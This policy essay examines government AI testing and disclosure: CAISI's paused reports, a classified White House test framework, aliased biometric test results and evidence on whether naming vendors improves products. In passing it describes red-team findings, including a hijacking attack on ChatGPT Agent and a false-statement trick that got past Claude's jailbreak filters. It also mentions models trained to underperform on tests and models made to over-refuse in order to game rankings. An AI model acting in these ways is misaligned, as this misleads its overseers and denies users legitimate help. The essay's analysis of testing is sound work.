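On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's account of the report, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies.

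The sources cited security as the reason for withholding reports. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The administration said much less on the record. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the *Journal* that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. That might explain a new division of labour, but it does not explain why reports would be withheld.

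Some government officials disagreed with the change and believed that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, according to the *Journal*'s unnamed sources. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier.

Security is a serious reason to withhold some findings, most clearly instructions that would help a reader repeat an attack. That reason is harder to apply to a single percentage on a public benchmark, especially since CAISI's GLM-5.2 report included the hacking scores of the model family that had alarmed officials. The administration may never have meant the halt to cover comparison scores, or it may have relaxed the rule for reports on Chinese models, but it has not explained which.

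Budd sent his letter of 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office. Budd accepted the security concern, praised the NSA's expertise and asked that the two bodies work together. He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and the companies that build tests. He also wanted American businesses to know about weaknesses in Chinese models before building on them, and cited CAISI's two DeepSeek reports.

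Within three weeks, CAISI resumed publishing reports of the kind he cited, though no public evidence links this to his letter. His wider request, that the administration allow publication of CAISI's research "to the extent possible", would also cover work on American models, but CAISI has published no such work since June.

The lack of public findings mattered more because the government was restricting access to the models at the same time. On 12 June it restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos over their hacking abilities, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Customers who lost access had no CAISI report to help them judge whether the danger justified the restrictions.

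In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to ABC News. By then, a second document was also not publicly available.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. On Monday 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It did not release the text, the measures to be used or the date companies would start following the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted that the benchmark had appeared to miss its deadline until the White House said the framework was on time.

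Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. The classification is easy to defend. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks worry the NSA most.

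The need to protect test questions does not explain why the administration is withholding the rest of the framework. Rules on who tests a model, how long a developer waits or how it can dispute a result would not help anyone cheat. NIST publishes such rules for the FRTE while keeping the test photographs secret. The administration may have other reasons for withholding the framework.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft of the review framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a left-right coalition called for publication in September. Stan objects that the preview was unfair because it largely left out developers of open-source models.

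A company that knows the procedure can plan a launch around a 30-day wait and have security-cleared staff ready, while a smaller one might learn what the government expects only when an official calls. The uncertainty is worse for a developer that lets people download its model, because it cannot recall the copies if the government objects after release. Consulting the three big companies first is defensible, since their models are the most likely to cross the threshold, but that does not explain why others still could not read the finished text a month later.

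CBS News confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that a lawsuit for the records has since produced 132 pages, almost all blacked out. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration declined in early November to hand over key documents.

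The June order also created a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds in other people's software, such as a hospital's records system. These findings have to be shared more widely than a model's score, because the software's makers and users must learn of a flaw before anyone can fix it. In mid-August the government cut the clearinghouse back. Faegre Drinker noted that it now sorts reports and removes duplicates before passing them to an existing system for coordinating repairs.

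### CAISI since the summer

The *Journal* had described a pause that would last until the June order was carried out. If the framework completed that work, the pause could have ended in August. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. That description is too broad, because CAISI published assessments of Chinese models, but the pause for American models had by then lasted five months, and the administration had announced no end date.

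CAISI had also lost two directors in a few months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was director for four days in April before officials reportedly pushed him out. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and later resigned. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This changes who sees findings early, and possibly who can influence their wording. Critics fear that political appointees could soften results to suit the technology industry. Others think the centre, which has a small budget and no permanent head, might gain money and standing from being closer to the president.

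Both could turn out to be right. The critics describe a risk and give no example of an altered report, but confidential reporting makes an example hard to find. If an official changed a sentence in a public report, the developer or an outside researcher might notice that it did not match the data. If the report were private, only the developer and government staff could notice. The developer may welcome a softer version, and staff could lose their jobs for speaking. The Associated Press's sources asked for anonymity to protect current staff.

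The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It said instead that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, named with his preferred term for AI, and had asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. In September he also asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

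The centre's newest publications, from December 2026, are about methods. One is a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, for example in making a weapon. Anyone may comment on it until 22 February 2027. The other covers how to prepare for incidents while training and testing advanced models. Outsiders can help decide how the centre should test an American model, but they still depend on the developer to learn the results.

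## What happens when results are published without names?

A government can also publish every test score but leave out the vendors' names. NIST bans anonymous entries in the FRTE but has allowed them in its tests of speech software. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) withholds the names when it tests products that check people's identity.

### NIST's speech tests

Since 1996, NIST has tested speaker recognition software, which estimates whether a particular person is speaking in a recording. A bank might use it to check a caller's identity. Under the rules for the 2012 round (NIST, 2012), NIST would put charts of every system's results on its website without naming the organisations that had entered, called "sites". A site could publish its own results and reprint the charts unaltered, but it needed another site's written permission to publish a comparison with it. Nobody could publicly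 claim to have won. Sites that broke these rules would be excluded from later rounds.

The rules did more to stop laboratories from advertising their rank than to hide it. If the laboratory with the second-lowest error rate published that figure, a reader could find it on NIST's chart and see that the laboratory had come second, even though the laboratory was not allowed to say so. A laboratory with a poor result could choose not to publish it, and outsiders could not tell which line on the chart belonged to that laboratory.

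Competing sites knew more than the public did, because every site in the main evaluation had to send someone to a two-day workshop in Orlando to describe its system. The evaluation was mainly a research exercise, in which sites ran the software on their own computers and sent NIST the output. Buyers could see how good the systems were overall, but the results didn't help them choose a supplier.

For a later challenge on telephone speech, NIST published a ranked table that mixes names with codes. Of the 33 entries, 22 have a team name, such as JHU-MIT or Veridas. The other 11 have a code, such as TEAM-CDPE-28, which tied for fourth place. NIST does not say beside the table whether these teams asked for anonymity or never chose a name.

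The teams listed under codes are only slightly concentrated at the bottom of the table, with three in the top third, three in the middle and five in the bottom. If teams hid because they had done badly, the concentration should be stronger. One coded team, TEAM-MGQG-50, had the lowest equal error rate of all, 2.33%. (This is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common. NIST ranked the teams on a different measure, which put this one eighth.) A team called katon kept its name on the table despite a rate of 49.32%, about as good as tossing a coin, although outsiders may be no more able to identify a team from a name like katon than from a code.

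Teams in the telephone challenge could republish the table but, unlike FRTE vendors, could not advertise their rank.

### The Biometric Technology Rally

DHS held its first Biometric Technology Rally in 2018. At these rallies, companies bring their equipment to a test hall in Maryland, where paid volunteers use it as they might at an airport. DHS publishes each product's results under an alias.

The aliases are meant to encourage companies to take risks, according to FedScoop's report on the 2019 round, *At DHS’s Biometric Technology Rally, fresh faces for hungry hardware*. "We want people to try hard things and be innovative here," said Arun Vemury, who led the programme. Idemia brought a mock-up of a station that scanned faces and fingerprints. RealNetworks planned to use its results to decide whether to invest further in the technology. DHS paid for the test, which Vemury estimated could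 cost up to $1 million, so the companies got their performance data almost free.

Companies may well be more cautious about showing a mock-up under their own names, but the five Rallies held up to 2022 offer no comparison because all of them used aliases.

Researchers who use the data later must also withhold the companies' names. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020), a study of images from the first Rally, calls the algorithms "face1" to "face5" and "iris" to comply with agreements between the organisers and the companies.

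Aliases change from one round to the next. Rank One Computing, now called ROC, was "Wabash" in 2019, according to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T Biometric Technology Rally results suggest face best for fast processing*. In 2020 it had two aliases, "Owens" for bare faces and "Pond" for masked ones, as the company revealed in *Rank One Continues Strong Performance in Most Recent DHS Biometric Technology Rally* (2021). Without the company's help, readers could not have tracked its software between years or even between tables. The FRTE makes this easy by publishing the company's name and version number.

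DHS does not publish which alias belongs to which vendor, but vendors may reveal their own. Innovatrics announced that it was "Charles", the best of three iris-matching systems in 2021. The data came with a note that DHS had given permission to share them, according to Biometric Update's *Innovatrics tops iris matching ranks in 2021 DHS biometrics rally*.

The 2022 round tested whether the technology could identify people walking in small groups. It began with six camera systems and ten matching systems, the software that compares a new photograph with stored ones. Two camera systems dropped out, leaving 40 combinations, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching*. The best combination identified 97.4% of people, and 17 of the 40 met DHS's 95% threshold.

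Most of the errors came from the cameras. The matching systems were nearly flawless, although Yevgeniy Sirotin, the principal investigator, said one had not done well. Defense Daily reported that DHS was not releasing any vendor's name.

By 9 March 2023, two weeks after DHS published the results, vendors had begun to identify themselves. The table shows what they had said by then, according to Biometric Update's *Vendors reveal achievements in DHS biometrics rally*.

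| Company | What it entered | Alias | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Matching system | Miami | 99.8% with three of the four cameras |
| Vision-Box | Matching system | Grant | 99.8% with two of the cameras |
| Corsight | Matching system | Tioga | Tied for the top result with all four cameras |
| Pangiam | Matching system | Not given; the press worked out that it was almost certainly Mill | A top result with three of the four cameras |
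| NEC | Matching system | Declined to give it | 99.8% with three of the four cameras |
| Thales | Two camera systems | Bison and Wilson | Bison met the threshold with nine of the ten matching systems |
| Thales | Matching system | None reported | None reported |

Readers could check Paravision's claim by looking up its alias, "Miami", in the DHS results. NEC claimed a top score without giving an alias, and readers could not tell from NEC's figure which system was its own because many had scored 99.8% with some of the cameras.

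No company in the account admitted to a poor score. Imageware announced before the test that it was taking part, but the account gives no result for it. Idemia and Rank One, which had entered earlier rounds, had not confirmed whether they were in this one.

### The unravelling argument

Economists have argued that this kind of silence should not last. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, Milgrom's in *Good News and Bad News*. In an earlier draft, Milgrom (1979) argued that buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

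Suppose that four vendors take a test and score 99, 95, 90 and 80. Each knows its own score and can prove it to buyers at no cost. At first nobody reveals anything, and buyers assume that every vendor is average:

(99 + 95 + 90 + 80) ÷ 4 = 91.

The vendors that scored 99 and 95 are better than buyers think, so they reveal their scores. Buyers now know that a silent vendor is one of the other two, whose average is (90 + 80) ÷ 2 = 85. The vendor that scored 90 is better than that, so it reveals its score as well. Only the vendor that scored 80 is still silent, so buyers know its score too.

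If vendors reliably identified themselves after a government published their scores under aliases, the government would not need to name them.

The argument should work well at the Rally. It assumes that sellers know their own quality, as Asseyer and Weksler point out in *Certification Design with Common Values*, and every Rally vendor can learn its own score. Buyers also start with more information than in the example, because DHS publishes all the scores, so they don't have to guess the average.

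### What happened in practice

Two weeks after the 2022 Rally's results were published without names, the makers of five of the ten matching systems had publicly claimed good results. No one had publicly claimed the other five. Only one of the ten systems had done badly, so about four vendors with respectable scores had stayed silent, and buyers could not tell them from the worst performer unless the vendors had told them privately.

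The same thing happened in the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which DHS held in 2025 for software that checks people's identity online. One track tested whether 16 systems could match a selfie to the photograph on an identity document. Five met all of DHS's stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Paravision and Shufti announced that they were among the five, and Incode (2026) later identified itself as a third. The coverage doesn't name the other two, although they could have advertised the same result. It also doesn't name the three vendors whose software wrongly rejected more than half of the genuine users.

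Some vendors have revealed the alias behind a weak score, but they also had a strong result to report. Aware disclosed the aliases of two systems that detect masks and other fakes held up to a camera. One missed a security threshold, as did all but one of its direct rivals, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*.

Incode had the best score of seven vendors for accepting genuine identity documents. But it accepted 13.79% of forged ones, missing the 10% threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. In a blog post about the same track, Incode wrote that its system had caught fraudulent documents at the required rates. Because Incode's alias was known, readers could compare the post with the DHS figures.

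These results fit the wider pattern described by Dranove and Jin (2010) in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. They reviewed research on disclosure, with a focus on health care, education and finance, and concluded that unravelling often does not happen in practice. They see this as a reason for someone other than the seller to publish information about quality. DHS publishes such information, but without the names that would connect scores to products.

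Unravelling can fail because buyers do not know who took part. DHS did not publish a list of its 2022 entrants. A buyer with that list could have narrowed the weak matching system down to the five whose vendors had not announced results, a one in five chance for each. If 50 companies sell such software and five have announced good results, a buyer without the list can only narrow it down to the other 45. The chance for each is then about 2%, too low to worry most buyers, and a company can truthfully say that many good products were not in the test.

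Buyers may also not notice when a vendor stays silent. An airport manager who reads that Paravision scored 99.8% has no particular reason to wonder which companies have issued no press release. In the example with four vendors, suppose buyers keep assuming that a silent vendor scores 91. The unravelling then stops after the first step, because silence makes the vendor with 90 look slightly better and the vendor with 80 look 11 points better.

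Finally, a vendor may lose nothing by staying silent. DHS is a potential customer, and it already knows who is behind each alias. Revealing an alias also exposes every score published under it, so a vendor with mixed results may prefer to quote its best score without revealing the alias, or to say nothing. An agency could create the pressure to disclose that the argument assumes by requiring every bidder for a contract to state whether it had entered the Rally and under what alias. A bidder that refused would then lose the sale.

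Buyers can still use aliased results to judge whether a technology works at all. In the identity document track, five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. A benefits office that planned to accept phone pictures of driving licences could learn from these results that it needed another safeguard.

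Choosing a product from anonymous results is harder. The best system in that track was "DVS 6", and a buyer could act on this only after Microblink (2026) announced that DVS 6 was its product. An earlier series of DHS tests led to official advice to choose document checkers with error rates below 10%. But Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that DHS did not publish the detailed results of the document-checking track. A buyer who wanted to follow the advice had to run a new test or rely on a vendor's claims.

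### Could aliases work for frontier models?

CAISI could publish scores for the five developers it has agreements with under the labels Model A to Model E, much as UK AISI has used colours in place of names. The participants would be known from the start, so a developer's silence about its label would reveal more than in the Rally. Once four developers had disclosed their labels, everyone would know the fifth.

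Readers might identify the models without any help from the developers. Shufti's announcement about the selfie test quoted two error rates, which were enough for Biometric Update to pick out its system from the 16 in the table. Idemia said only that its system for detecting fakes had met all the thresholds, but just one system in its group had done that, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

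Frontier developers publish many benchmark scores when they release a model, and CAISI has published some too. If CAISI later listed three models under aliases with ExploitBench scores of 57%, 41% and 38%, anyone with its July report on GLM-5.2 could identify them as Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

CAISI could publish less precise scores. Rounded to the nearest 20 points, these three become 60%, 40% and 40%, so readers could no longer tell GPT-5.5 from Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview would still stand out, and the most dangerous model is probably the one readers most want to identify. An average, like the one for the American models in the Kimi K3 assessment, hides individual models better, but it also hides whether one is much more dangerous than the rest.

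An alias would protect an unreleased model better than a released one, because there would be no public scores to compare it with. The protection might last only until the developer released the model and published its own results.

CAISI could also give each model a new alias for every test, as DHS did with "Owens" and "Pond". A reader who recognised a model in the hacking table could not then look up its safeguards score. But nobody outside government could see whether the model best at hacking also had the weakest safeguards, which may be the most important thing such tables could show.

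Whether developers would reveal their own aliases depends on what the test measures. If it measured safeguards, the developer with the strongest ones would have a strong reason to reveal its alias first, and the others would come under pressure to follow. A high hacking score might attract security firms but alarm regulators, while a low one might reassure the public but disappoint customers. The unravelling argument assumes that buyers and sellers agree on which scores are good, so it cannot be used to predict which developer would reveal its alias first after a hacking test, or whether any would.

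## Do named results make products better than private reports do?

The usual argument for named rankings is that public embarrassment gives a vendor a reason to improve. A vendor listed under an alias avoids that embarrassment. The argument for confidential reporting is that a developer can fix a flaw once it knows exactly what the flaw is, and it can learn this in private.

### How a published name could put pressure on a vendor

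Buyers are the most obvious source of pressure. If an airport can see that one company's passport gates would wrongly stop 108 travellers a day and another's only 40, it can buy from the second, and the first must improve or lose sales. This works only if the airport reads the results, cares about the kind of error they measure and is free to switch. An airport halfway through a ten-year contract can complain to its supplier but can't easily change to another.

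Few investors have a view on false match rates. A score matters to them if they expect it to affect sales or to bring lawsuits or new laws. Some Amazon shareholders cited an audit of face-analysis software in a letter to the company, but they were asking it to stop selling face recognition to the police, not to improve the software.

Reporters and legislators need a finding they can explain in a sentence and a company they can ask about it. Legislators can hold a hearing or change the law, but both are slow ways to get a product fixed.

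Engineers may want to beat their rivals whether or not customers see the results, but only if they respect the test and know which vendor earned each score. Pride is probably the easiest of these pressures to create and the hardest to measure, since companies don't announce that rivalry led them to improve their software.

Any test also gives the developer information, whether or not the results are published. If a product improves after a public test, the publicity may not have caused the improvement.

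### An audit that named three companies

The closest test of naming vendors in AI is several years old and was run by academics rather than a government. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) followed up an earlier audit called Gender Shades. In May 2017, Gender Shades tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, the maker of Face++, that classified people in photographs as male or female. The software was wrong for up to 34.7% of women with darker skin and for less than 1% of men with lighter skin.

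The auditors sent the results, with company names removed, to the three companies on 19 December 2017. *The New York Times* published the companies' names on 9 February 2018. On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same three products and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

In the table, the gap is the software's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
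|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies improved a great deal, and by August 2018 each had a lower error rate than Kairos or Amazon. But the 2017 error rates for Kairos and Amazon are missing, which is a serious weakness. Amazon's could have been 9% or 20%, and if it was 20%, Amazon improved more than any of the named companies. Raji and Buolamwini accept that their data cannot show how fast the unnamed companies were improving.

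The companies differed in other ways. The first audit chose its targets partly for their market share, and Kairos was a small private firm with less money to spend on new training data than Microsoft. With only five companies, one unusual firm can change the overall result.

Kairos is still an informative case because it knew about the problem. Its founder had responded publicly to the first audit, saying the issue mattered to him personally as a minority founder. Six months later, the company's software still misclassified 22.5% of women with darker skin. Awareness alone had not closed the gap, though Kairos may have been working on it.

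IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice and only two weeks after the first press report, so it had probably started work before it was publicly named. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190. Because the private reports were to be followed by publication, the study cannot separate the effects of the two. IBM might have acted on the private report alone, or because it knew that the auditors would soon publish.

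IBM also ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin, whereas the follow-up found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. A vendor may report such a figure sincerely, but a buyer who saw only IBM's number would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Raji and Buolamwini's paper then named Amazon, which attacked the research methods but later released an updated product. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that both Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly criticised them. It also warns that audits may lead companies to improve only on the tasks for which auditors publish results. This is decent evidence that publicity directs vendors' effort, which means that whoever designs a ranking also partly decides what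 vendors will neglect.

### NIST's results for different groups of people

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising their face. In December 2019 NIST reported that most of the 189 face recognition algorithms it had tested also worked less well for some groups than for others. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

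Some developers supplied highly accurate search algorithms in which NIST could detect no difference in false matches between groups, according to the summary of its findings reprinted by Explore AI Ethics (2019). Buyers could use this finding because NIST named the developers.

NIST now keeps a public table of these differences for named one-to-one algorithms, last updated in March 2025. *FRTE Demographics* gives each algorithm's best and worst false match rates among groups defined by age, sex and region of birth, and the ratio between them.

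*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, found that the ten best algorithms produced on average about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as many for women as for men. The top algorithm confused two Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 comparisons, and two West African women over 65 about once in 50.

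Some of this may come from the data. The narrowest groups have fewer photographs, so their rates are less certain. If a passport office files a picture under the wrong name, a correct match can also be counted as false. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the federation that the racial difference in practice is a factor of about 1.5. He has an interest in a low figure, but he also sees how the software behaves outside NIST's laboratory.

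*Face Recognition*, a slide deck that NIST's Patrick Grother presented in June 2026, shows that the differences remain (Grother, 2026). Among men aged 20 to 35, an Innovatrics algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of different men born in Poland and about 1 in 1,600 pairs born in Vietnam.

### Publicity or technical progress?

Overall accuracy has improved greatly while NIST has been publishing vendors' names. Between 2020 and 2025, the rate of missed matches fell to a third of its starting level in one-to-one tests of good-quality frontal photographs, and to a fifth in searches of mugshots. How much the rankings contributed is unknown, because neural networks and training collections also improved throughout the industry in those years, and NIST has no comparison group of vendors whose scores stayed secret.

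The differences between groups are a slightly better test. Every algorithm in the table has the same overall false match rate, about one in 33,000, so a vendor can improve its ratio only by spreading its false matches more evenly. If public naming strongly influenced vendors, most of them should have narrowed their gaps once NIST began to publish them.

The Federation of American Scientists looked at eight companies that had algorithms among the 20 most accurate and had submitted at least four versions. It compared three ratios: West Africans to Eastern Europeans, women to men, and people over 65 to people aged 20 to 35. Toshiba, Idemia and ROC reduced all three. SenseTime's ratios grew, and the other four companies had mixed results.

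NIST had named all eight, so naming was not enough to make every vendor act. Three clearly succeeded, but confidential reporting might have produced the same number of successes, or none. NIST's test of age-estimation software is more encouraging. Differences between demographic groups were falling among the newest algorithms in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. However, that test also lacks a comparison group whose results were kept confidential.

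Klare said NIST's evaluations had helped by showing his company differences between racial groups, which it then took steps to reduce. This is good evidence that testing improves products, but weaker evidence that naming vendors does, because NIST could have given his company the same figures privately.

### Restaurants

Economists have studied a government that kept testing as before and changed only who saw the results. Inspectors in Los Angeles County had scored restaurants' hygiene for years, but restaurants did not have to show customers their scores. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county voted for public grades a month later, and from January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a grade card to put in its window.

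*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared restaurants before and after they received a card. It used every inspection from 1996 to 1998, tax records of each restaurant's revenue, and hospital admissions for all of California. Inspections came at random times, and cities within the county made the cards compulsory on different dates, so the study could compare restaurants under different rules in the same month.

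Restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by an estimated 5%. A restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by 20%.

In cities where owners could choose whether to display the card, hygiene improved almost as much as where they had to. This is close to what the unravelling argument predicts and to what did not happen at the Biometric Technology Rally. Diners knew that there was a standard card, and an empty window is easy to notice. (Jin and Leslie add that owners may simply have expected the cards to become compulsory soon.)

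Scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors grade more leniently, knowing that a B will now cost the restaurant money. Jin and Leslie used the hospital figure, which showed a fall in illness, to argue that the kitchens really had improved.

That part of the study is now in doubt. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used better hospital data and found that the 20% fall did not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state in the years before the cards were introduced. Illness then dropped sharply across Southern California in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their grading, as a summary of the working paper by Ho and colleagues also explains. The same statistical method also showed an "effect" of the cards when applied to places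 that had no cards.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title and stood by their conclusion. They conceded that the fall in foodborne illness in Los Angeles was statistically significant only when compared with central and northern California, and not with the rest of Southern California. In the full title of *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) also asked whether grading in one county had cut illness by 20% across the whole region.

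Ho and colleagues make the stronger case on illness, because the neighbouring counties are the natural comparison and they improved too. Without the hospital result, lenient inspectors are also harder to rule out as the reason for higher scores. Grades became inflated in San Diego, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

Restaurant letter grades in New York City offer some support for public grading. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reported that Salmonella infections in the city fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state from 2011 to 2015, compared with the years before grading began. But this is one city, and something else may have changed there at the same time.

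The change in customers' behaviour is still relevant to AI. Diners responded to a single letter grade, posted where they were about to spend money, that told them about a risk to their own health. NIST's face recognition tables take far more effort to read. An AI vendor's customers are more likely to respond if the result appears in the document they use to choose a product, such as a government's purchasing catalogue, and if the failure it measures would affect them directly.

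Inflated grades are less of a worry in the FRTE than in restaurant inspections because NIST scores products with software, not with inspectors who might be lenient. The risk is greater in frontier AI testing, where human testers often have to judge whether a model's answer would have helped an attacker.

### Surgeons

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery by hospital and by surgeon. Surgeons can lower their death rates by operating better or by operating on people who are less likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) used national records of elderly patients to compare those two states with the rest of the country.

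They found that report cards led surgeons and hospitals to choose healthier patients. The cards also helped match patients with hospitals better suited to their condition. But overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, and the sickest did worst. Jin and Leslie themselves cited an earlier version of this work as an example of information that can leave people worse off. Leslie later warned that health insurers might similarly change their behaviour to earn the best grade, even where the criteria did not suit them (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

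An FRTE vendor cannot avoid difficult photographs the way a surgeon can turn away difficult patients, because NIST chooses the photographs. A frontier developer would have more room to avoid difficult cases. If the government ranked models by how rarely they help with dangerous biology, a developer could reach first place by training its model to refuse every question that mentions a virus. The model would then also refuse a hospital laboratory's ordinary question about influenza. To discourage this, the government could publish a second score for how often each model refuses legitimate requests, though a developer could tune its model to that test as well.

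### Flaws that companies fixed after private reports

Private reporting has a practical advantage over a ranking based on secret photographs because the tester can show the developer exactly what went wrong. CAISI and UK AISI, for example, can give a developer the whole attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic both described this work on 12 September 2025. The clearest case in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) concerns ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in it. Its testers first thought the product's other defences made the flaws harmless, but then found that a skilled attacker could combine the flaws with a hijacking attack, take control of the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one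 business day of hearing about them.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through two product releases that summer. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its rules, and some to retrain the filters that look for harmful content. According to OpenAI, UK AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger.

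Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government tests of the filters that protect its Claude models from jailbreaks. The testers found weaknesses before and after release. Adding a false statement to the text was enough to get past the filter, and Anthropic patched this weakness. The testers also built a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of blocking only that attack. Anthropic was still using a third finding to improve its defences when it published the account.

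The testers had help that no outside attacker would get. OpenAI gave UK AISI models with reduced safeguards, let it read the reasoning of the systems that monitor for misuse, and kept account bans from interrupting the tests. Anthropic supplied design documents and showed the testers the filter's score for each attempt. Companies would be foolish to give the public this access, and they might give a government less of it if they expected the results to become public.

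These accounts are good evidence that private reports lead to repairs. UK AISI said it was pleased the companies had shared them and directed readers to both, which it would be unlikely to do if they were badly wrong. But the companies chose what to describe, and their own staff, other outside testers or members of the public paid to find bugs might have found some of the same flaws a little later anyway.

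The companies' accounts describe flaws they fixed, but don't let outsiders work out how often a report leads to a repair. Suppose UK AISI sent OpenAI 14 reports. OpenAI might have fixed all 14, or it might have fixed nine and decided the other five were too expensive to fix or too unlikely to matter. The phrase "some of these" fits both cases. Anthropic gives neither a total nor any repair times.

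One business day can't fairly be compared with the 66 to 190 days that the face-analysis companies took, because closing a security hole is usually quicker than retraining a model on new data. OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to hurry, since the flaws in ChatGPT Agent put its own users at risk. OpenAI gives no repair times for the biological safeguards, which mainly protect people who may never have used ChatGPT.

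Security researchers often combine private and public reporting. They tell the company about a flaw, give it time to make repairs, and then publish the flaw even if the company hasn't fixed it. Gender Shades copied this procedure. A government could do something similar for frontier models without publishing the attacks. For each developer, it could publish how many serious flaws it had reported to the company, how many remained unfixed, and the typical repair time. These figures would still need careful interpretation, because testers with more access would find more flaws, which could make the most cooperative developer look the worst.

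### When the customer is not the victim

Market discipline works best when the person who pays for a product also suffers from its faults. A diner who ignores a C hygiene grade in a restaurant's window may be ill the next day. The most serious harm from frontier models would often fall on people other than the customer. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the patients suffer, while the model's other customers may notice nothing.

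An example with invented figures shows how little a score might do in that case. Suppose two models are equally capable, but one has weaker safeguards and refuses fewer requests. Once a year, a criminal uses that model for an attack that costs a hospital $50 million. If the model has 10 million customers, the damage comes to $5 per customer. But the hospital bears the whole cost, so a customer who would pay even $1 a year to avoid needless refusals will choose the model with weaker safeguards. Publishing a safeguards score would not change that choice, and customers could use the score to find that model.

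Buyers still care to some extent. A bank may avoid a model with a bad name, and a hospital may refuse to do business with a company whose product helped someone attack it. Investors would care much more if victims could make the developer pay for the damage. Their interest would then depend on the courts, where the published score would serve as evidence.

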